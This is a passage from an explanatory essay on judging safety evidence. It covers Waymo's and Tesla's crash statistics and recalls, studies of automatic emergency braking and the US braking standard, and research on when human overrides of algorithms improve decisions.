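Human mileage data come as annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust its comparison for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human and Waymo data may also cover different periods. In Waymo's 2025 downloads, the human benchmark came from 2022, while the cars' miles ran from 2020 to 2025. Crash rates can change quickly. For example, the police-reported rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2024.

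Speed may be a bigger problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The study had no mileage figures by speed limit, and the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. But if Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do, their crashes would be less severe however well they drive.

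### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's published figures look even simpler. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles for Teslas driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and one per 963,000 miles for those driven without it. It gave the US average as one per 702,000 miles. These equal 0.15, 1.04 and 1.42 crashes per million miles, so driving with Autopilot appears to be about 90% safer than average.

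Drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, however, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. A human driver also supervises Autopilot and can take over when the traffic gets difficult. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system switched off within five seconds of the impact, but if it switched off earlier, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

The choice of roads could by itself produce a large difference in crash rates, even if a system had no effect on safety. For example, cars might crash 0.5 times per million miles on freeways and twice per million on other roads, with or without the system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles driven without it, drivers would have 0.65 crashes per million miles with the system and 1.55 without. The crash rate would be 58% lower with the system, entirely because of where drivers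 used it.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, tried to correct for such differences in a 2021 paper. In the Tesla data he used, the crash rate appeared to be 43% lower with Autopilot than without it. After he adjusted for road type, it was only 10% lower, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, it was 11% higher. He had to estimate both adjustments from other data, so the result is weak evidence that Autopilot is dangerous, but it is much better evidence that Tesla's comparison can't show that Autopilot is safe.

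Miles between crashes, the measure Tesla prefers, can mislead too. An increase from 250,000 miles per crash to 500,000 halves the number of crashes over the same distance driven, but another 250,000-mile increase, from 750,000 to a million, reduces crashes by only a quarter.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. To estimate the true injury-crash rate, a researcher therefore has to divide the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

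Waymo applies this correction to its baseline for crashes with any injury, bringing it to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, or 82% lower. Without the correction, the baseline would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities and that it has no margin of error for the 32% estimate.

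It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag crashes. People probably report most of those, but any unreported ones would make the human baseline too low and Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

### How much could be luck

The rates and percentages on Waymo's page imply 3 serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. These counts work out to the published rates of 0.01 and 0.21 crashes per million miles.

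Three is a small number, so Waymo might simply have been lucky. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would average μ crashes over some distance in the long run, then:

probability of exactly *k* crashes = μ^*k* × e^(−μ) ÷ *k*!

The 95% interval contains the averages that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 3 crashes, it runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At an average of 8.77, a fleet would have 3 or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.62 it would have 3 or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval is equivalent to 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles.

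The risk ratio (the risk with the system divided by the risk without it) is 3 ÷ 58, or about 0.05. Its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15, a reduction of between 85% and 99%, so luck alone is a very poor explanation. A mistake in the baseline could explain the whole difference only if the baseline were more than six times too high.

There is much less evidence for some cities. The counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. The last column is the top of the 95% interval divided by the number expected of human drivers, so a value above 1 means the cars could be more dangerous than people.

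| | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Expected of human drivers | Highest plausible risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| **San Francisco** | 82.4 | 2 | 32.6 | 0.22 |
| **Los Angeles** | 67.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 0.37 |
| **Austin** | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| **Atlanta** | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.94 |
| **All five** | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 0.15 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta. This is correct but means little, because average human drivers would also cover 8.6 million miles without a serious crash about 15% of the time.

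For records like Atlanta's, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. The probability of no crashes is e^(−μ), which is 5% when μ is about 3. So if a fleet has no crashes in *n* miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For Atlanta that is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22. (The table uses 3.7 in place of 3, because its intervals also allow for error in the other direction.)

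More miles can quickly strengthen the evidence. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply 3 serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected. By June, the cars had driven about 51 million more miles and the expected number had risen to 58. The count was still 3, although police reports for the latest cases may have been missing.

### Why deaths support a weaker conclusion

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this arithmetic to deaths. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

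Waymo's fleet could now drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, and it has already driven 271.3 million in total. But the test allows no deaths over that distance, and Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo could hardly have prevented this, but the crash counts because human death rates also include crashes involving blameless drivers. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

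The national death rate isn't a good baseline either, since it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than crashed vehicles. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a better one. In the areas where Waymo operated, and away from freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

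Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but its serious-injury category includes them, so probably no more than 3 of its crashes were fatal. If all 3 were, the 95% interval would extend to 8.8 and include the human figure of 6. If only 1 was, the interval would end at 5.6, just below the human figure. With numbers this small, a difference of one or two crashes can change whether Waymo's record on deaths looks better than that of human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

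It is reasonable to expect cars that cause so few serious injuries to cause fewer deaths as well. Waymo also reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a manufacturer's simulation is weaker evidence than miles on the road, and driverless cars might kill in unusual ways that seldom cause lesser injuries first.

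### Who did the counting

Waymo chose the method, supplied the mileage and published the result. It took the crash data from reports that NHTSA requires, which makes hiding a crash risky, though companies have still omitted details. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

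Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. In its release notes for January 2025, Waymo acknowledged that it had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as causing no injury in an earlier download, although its published rates were based on the correct classification.

Teoh and colleagues made the most useful independent check. They read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes and, to be cautious, counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis.

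Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so the rate ratio was 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). This 68% reduction covers ordinary crashes as well as serious ones, so it doesn't contradict the 95% reduction Waymo reported. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

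The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco, but this mix of cities doesn't explain the overall reduction, because weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%.

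Baselines can also vary widely between careful analysts, as they do for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest is presumably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Even against the lower baseline, Waymo's own figure of 0.67 for its cars means they have about half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

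The IIHS study is independent of Waymo's analysis, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote, often with parts blacked out. Some of its crash counts were also too small to be conclusive. It found 3 crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists over its longer record, compared with 65 expected of human drivers.

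Insurance claims are another check, because injured people have a reason to file them whatever a company tells its regulator. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. When the comparison was limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

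Waymo took part in the studies, so they don't fully resolve the complaint that the company is assessing its own safety. Insurers also want more evidence. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair costs of crashes before its members charge differently for automated miles.

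### What critics of the comparison say

The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and critics say a machine should have to beat a good driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including drunk ones. But a careful, sober person deciding whether to ride in one should compare it with her own driving. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. If it were half the average, Waymo's 3 serious crashes would compare with 29 for these drivers, and the highest plausible risk ratio would be 0.30.

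Driverless cars can crash with no one inside to be hurt, which lowers their injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are also down 82%. This is a good defense of the general claim that its cars crash less, but some of the reduction in injuries must still come from cars being empty.

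Fault matters to some critics too. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, where it had 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. At intersections it had 15 compared with 404 expected. A car has limited control over what the driver behind it does, though it can avoid braking unexpectedly.

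Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote workers in situations the software has trouble interpreting, so some people doubt that the software deserves credit for the safety record. This hardly matters to a passenger, who relies on the car and the remote staff together, because the crash rate measures the two combined. It matters more for predicting what will happen if too few remote workers are available. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. The company said the dark traffic lights had caused a surge of requests to its staff.

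Rare catastrophes are harder to assess. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that they seldom happen and that Waymo's cars stick to city streets the company has mapped in advance. Thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so one bad update could affect all of them on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. The Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent, so its interval doesn't account for this risk. It also pools many versions of the software over six years, so a good average doesn't guarantee that the latest version is safe.

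### Faults that cause no crash

Driving past a stopped school bus while children are crossing is very dangerous, but it changes a car's crash rate only if the car hits one of them. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

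NHTSA began looking into these incidents in October 2025. That December, Waymo issued a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry and listed further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software in every car. Waymo reported no collisions.

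Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure for this fault because a car might drive for weeks without meeting a stopped school bus. Dividing its failures by millions of miles therefore makes them look rare. It would be more useful to compare the share of stopped buses that the car passes illegally with the share that human drivers pass illegally, but Waymo's crash data contain neither figure.

The same gap appears on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) describes Waymo's June recall of almost 4,000 cars whose software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,791 cars that might drive onto flooded roads, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

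The freeway problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when cars drove into an active construction zone. A day later, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo has since recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice, once for driving in closed lanes and once because the cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

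*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, without waiting for someone to get hurt. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, and it will have to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before California lets them back.

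Eleven incursions in six weeks showed that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed at a task on which lives depend. A defender of Waymo could object that the cars had a far better safety record than the drivers around them, and that regulators were reacting to alarming videos. However, that record came from city streets, and there was no freeway crash rate to weigh against the incursions. California continued to let the cars carry passengers on city streets, where 271.3 million miles of evidence supported their use.

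## Automatic emergency braking: reliable at one task, weaker at another

Waymo's record on city streets was a poor guide to how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes. Drivers of ordinary cars face a similar problem with automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car that is about to crash. It prevents about half of the crashes in which one car rear-ends another, but fewer than a tenth of those in which a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

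### When to brake

Sensors at the front of the car, usually a camera, a radar or both, detect a vehicle or person ahead. Like TCAS, the software divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to collision. If that time is short, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains that the system then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

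The faster a car is going, the earlier it must brake. With hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared), a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. To avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, it must start braking about 0.7 seconds before the collision would happen at the lower speed and 1.7 seconds before at the higher. In that extra second the driver might steer round the obstacle. Toyota raised a similar problem with the US regulator NHTSA, whose *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) replies to carmakers' objections. Toyota said engineers can allow for bends and parked cars but can't predict what the driver ahead intends to do.

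Braking earlier therefore prevents more crashes but also causes more needless stops, the same kind of trade-off as with the pressure threshold for glaucoma. Needless braking can itself cause a crash, because the car behind may not stop in time.

### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) combined nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it (95% interval 48% to 50%).

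PARTS had no mileage data for the cars, so it could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it estimated exposure by counting how many cars with and without automatic brakes were hit from behind. A car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind whether or not it has automatic brakes, so these counts roughly indicate how much each group drives in traffic. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

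| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | First count ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With automatic braking** | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| **Without it** | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives an odds ratio of 0.42, which would mean a 58% reduction. But cars with the system are newer, and different people may drive them in different places. The reduction fell to 49% when PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit, the vehicle's type and age, and several other factors.

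Some bias probably remains. Age and sex are weak predictors of how cautiously someone drives, and cautious people may be more likely to buy cars with safety equipment. The carmakers that supplied the data also sell the system, although IIHS, which insurers fund, had earlier found almost the same figure, 50%. The interval of 48% to 50% accounts only for chance, so the true effect could lie outside it.

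The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. The later figure is less certain because almost every recent car has the system, which left PARTS few without it for comparison. New cars also tend to crash less anyway, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of that effect based on the trend in older models. Better equipment is still a plausible explanation for the improvement, since models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also prevented fewer crashes on the road.

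Some drivers can expect less benefit than the average. The system prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark, on wet roads and on bends, and it was less effective in full-size pickups. It was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, though PARTS had fewer of these crashes to study.

### Injuries

Automatic emergency braking prevents half of rear-end crashes, including some that would have caused serious injuries. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used the same data to study crashes that caused injuries. The system reduced rear-end crashes with what PARTS calls moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8% (interval 36.2% to 46.9%).

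The label "moderate or worse" is a little misleading, since police recorded only a suspected minor injury in nearly 90% of these crashes. The lower figure for serious and fatal injuries may reflect crashes at very high speed or with impaired drivers, which the system isn't designed to handle. There were too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

These percentages combine crashes that the system prevented with crashes that it made milder. If a car slows from 50 mph to 15 before hitting the one in front, a crash that would have put someone in hospital may only dent a bumper, and so not count in the injury figures.

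### Pedestrians and cyclists

Many cars also brake automatically for pedestrians. In the January study, cars with this feature had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (interval 3% to 14%). In the November analysis, the reduction was 8.5%, and 10% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Newer models seemed to do better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

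The 9% figure depends heavily on the statistical adjustments for the cars' age and use. The raw counts give a reduction of 26%, so different adjustments could change the estimate substantially. In 2022, IIHS estimated a reduction of 25% to 27%. Some systems in the PARTS data may not have been built to recognise cyclists, which would lower the average. But even 27% is far below the figure for rear-end crashes.

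Pedestrians are probably harder to brake for because they can step out from behind a parked car, and because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. PARTS found no clear difference between day and night, but its data covered only about 4,200 crashes involving cars with the feature, which may be too few to show a difference.

It makes sense to leave the system on, since it reduces both kinds of crash. But people should rely on it more for preventing rear-end crashes than for protecting pedestrians. An insurer could reasonably expect cars with the system to have about half as many rear-end crashes. A city that wants to protect children at a crossing should still slow the traffic.

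Neither figure justifies looking away from the road. Both reflect the combined performance of drivers and brakes, including any carelessness the system had already caused. If a driver watches the road less than those drivers did and gets into 10% more situations that would lead to hitting a pedestrian, she loses the whole 9% benefit. She would have to get into nearly twice as many dangerous situations with the car ahead to lose the 49% benefit, but about half of those crashes still happen even when the system works as measured.

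### Braking for no reason

Drivers sometimes report that their cars brake hard on an empty road. This objection is about accuracy, so a count of needless stops per million miles would largely settle it. In its 2024 reply, NHTSA said there was too little data to estimate how often such braking happens.

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after receiving 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That was about one complaint for every 6,100 cars. But most drivers who experience needless braking probably never report it to a regulator, and a single car may do it many times. The count also doesn't account for how far the cars had travelled. The complaints were a good reason to investigate, but they can't be used to compare Honda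 with another make.

Recalls show that some automatic emergency braking systems have had faults, but not how common those faults were. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and could trigger the emergency brakes. NHTSA has opened several other investigations into needless braking, and other manufacturers have issued recalls because a car that brakes unexpectedly could be hit from behind.

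The PARTS method can't measure this harm, and could even count it in the system's favour. If a car brakes for nothing and the car behind hits it, the method treats the crash as a sign of extra exposure. If needless braking had raised the number of hit-from-behind crashes by 5% among cars with the system, the true reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead would be about 46% instead of 49%. That error wouldn't overturn the main result, but the extra crashes from behind would also have to count against the system.

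### Whether drivers leave it on

People who found automatic braking intolerable would presumably turn it off, but PARTS recorded only whether a car left the factory with the system. MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the partnership, says in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) that future studies will try to find out whether the system was on at the time of the crash.

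The best-known figures date from 2018, when Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS reported on cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn or brake for a crash ahead were switched on in 93% of the cars that had them, compared with 51% for systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane or steer them back. This difference is not surprising, because a lane system can react every time someone changes lanes without signalling, while an emergency brake should rarely act.

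Lane-keeping aids may have prevented so few crashes partly because drivers switch them off. In the January study, cars that could steer themselves back into their lane had only 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. If half the drivers had turned the feature off, and were otherwise like the rest, the reduction among those who used it would be about 10%. Correcting for drivers who turned off automatic braking would raise its 49% reduction to only about 53%.

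### The US standard

Carmakers fitted automatic brakes to nearly all new US cars without a law requiring it. Twenty of them pledged to do so in 2016, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that they had fulfilled the pledge. The pledge's standard was low, since a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

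In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make automatic emergency braking compulsory, and the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. The standard requires cars to avoid touching a vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 62 mph, and to avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and darkness. It also includes two tests for needless braking and bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

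The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that no car NHTSA tested had passed every run. It wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. A car that avoids contact in 95% of runs would meet that standard more than 99% of the time, but would succeed in all seven runs only 70% of the time. NHTSA refused, pointing out that one reasonably cheap model had come close to meeting its standard without being designed for it.

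The carmakers also argued that a ban on any contact would force them to make the brakes more sensitive, causing more needless braking. Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 6 mph. NHTSA replied that the carmakers had no data showing needless braking would increase, and that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs. By that estimate, needless braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

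That is a strong argument for having a rule, but a weaker one for choosing this rule over the carmakers' version. NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and about 2,200 lesser ones each year, which is 4.9% of the rule's benefit to pedestrians. A fairly modest increase in rear-end crashes could cancel a gain of that size, and neither side could say whether the stricter version would cause such an increase.

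The Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, but the proposal isn't final. In the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

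Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of the system. But that figure includes cars that meet only the much easier voluntary standard, so it doesn't show that carmakers could meet the federal one by 2029. If carmakers improved nothing before the deadline, selling cars with weaker automatic braking for two more years would lead to about 724 more deaths over the many years those cars stay on the road. Some carmakers will improve their systems sooner, so the actual number should be lower. NHTSA has asked the public and the industry for data on needless braking, which neither side had in 2024.

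## Deciding who prevails when person and machine disagree

An automatic emergency brake acts on its own, but many machines only make recommendations, which a person can follow or override. Who has the final say matters only when the person and the machine disagree. Overrides improve results only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases the person overrides.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether that condition holds. Suppose a program and a doctor each label the same 1,000 scans as healthy or diseased. The program labels 900 correctly and the doctor 800. They agree on 800 scans, 750 of them correctly. On the 200 where they disagree, the program is right in 150 cases and the doctor in 50.

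| Who prevails in the 200 disagreements | Disagreements settled correctly | Total correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the doctor** | 50 | 800 |
| **A coin toss** | 100 | 850 |
| **Always the program** | 150 | 900 |
| **The doctor in 40 cases (right in 30), otherwise the program** | 170 | 920 |
| **Whoever is right** | 200 | 950 |

If the doctor insists on her own view every time, the pair gets 100 more scans wrong than the program would alone. If she overrides the program in only 40 cases and is right in 30, the pair does better than either would alone. She can be the weaker judge overall and still improve the results if she can tell which of her disagreements to act on. The sociologist who knew about the professor's broken leg had that kind of knowledge.

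The condition changes when one error costs more than the other. In the boiler example, a missed fault cost €50,000 and a needless shutdown €1,000. If the machine reports that the boiler is sound and the operator wants to shut it down, overriding the machine saves money on average if the operator is right more than 2% of the time. If the machine reports a fault and the operator wants to keep running, the operator has to be right more than 98% of the time. A factory could therefore let any operator stop the boiler but require a further check before anyone restarts it while the machine reports a fault.

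### How well people choose their overrides

Bail judges in one large city in the eastern United States mostly failed to meet the condition. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, along with its recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrode the recommendation.

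As in the New York bail study, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and her colleagues used the lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for releasing more people.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the study covered only 62 judges, so that group was about six people.

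The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave too much importance to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

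A court that wanted to keep the good overrides would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out. It couldn't pick out the better judges by seniority, because Angelova and colleagues found that they and the other judges had similar years of experience. Another option is to make overriding harder, in the hope that people will do it only when they have a strong reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that Pennsylvania's child-welfare workers were less likely to follow their tool's scores when the scores were wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

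### When a person with AI does worse than AI alone

Bail is only one task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). The first figure is relevant to a hospital whose doctors must by law make the diagnosis, because it is choosing between doctors with AI and doctors without it. The second is relevant to a company that could let the AI decide alone.

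The average also combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks that Cabrera and colleagues tested with the same set-up in a single experiment show the difference.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
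| **Identifying birds in photographs** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's bad overrides outnumbered their good ones by 4 per 100 hotel reviews, whereas with birds, good overrides outnumbered bad ones by 17 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, since someone who can't tell a warbler from a finch has little basis for judging whether the program has identified a finch correctly. Their suggestion also implies that human oversight tends to improve accuracy least where the machine's advantage over people is greatest.

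Comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, person or machine, is slightly unfair to the combination, because the researchers picked the winner after seeing the results. Someone choosing in advance might pick the wrong one, and chance will sometimes have raised the winner's score. This could explain part of an average as small as −0.23, but it could hardly explain the gap between 0.46 and −0.54.

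Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, though a second AI model largely agreed with the first.

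Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This avoids many disagreements because each part has only one decision-maker. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the division of labour may not have caused the improvement, because the experiments that divided tasks this way may have differed in other ways too.

Some psychologists think these averages understate how well people can work with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and so had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

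When participants saw both the correct answers and the AI's explanations, person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), though with only 24 results the true figure could be zero or below. When they saw explanations but no answers, the pair did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so Berger and colleagues treat the link between feedback and performance as something to investigate further. If the link holds, the poor results apply to people who are new to a system. A radiologist who never learns what happened to her patients might remain effectively new to it for years.

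Sometimes the person's and the machine's answers can be combined, so that neither has to prevail. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Pooling diagnoses from people and AI systems was more accurate than pooling those from only people or only AI systems, because the two make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A hospital could have the doctor and the program each record an answer before seeing the other's, then combine the answers by a fixed rule.

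Pooling human and machine judgments doesn't work in a cockpit. Averaging an order to climb with an order to descend gives level flight, which may keep the aircraft on a collision course, so someone has to decide beforehand which order the pilots should follow.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS, the airliner collision avoidance system, first extends the paths of both aircraft in a straight line at their present speeds. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, it issues a resolution advisory. It chooses the advisory in two steps, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes in simplified form.

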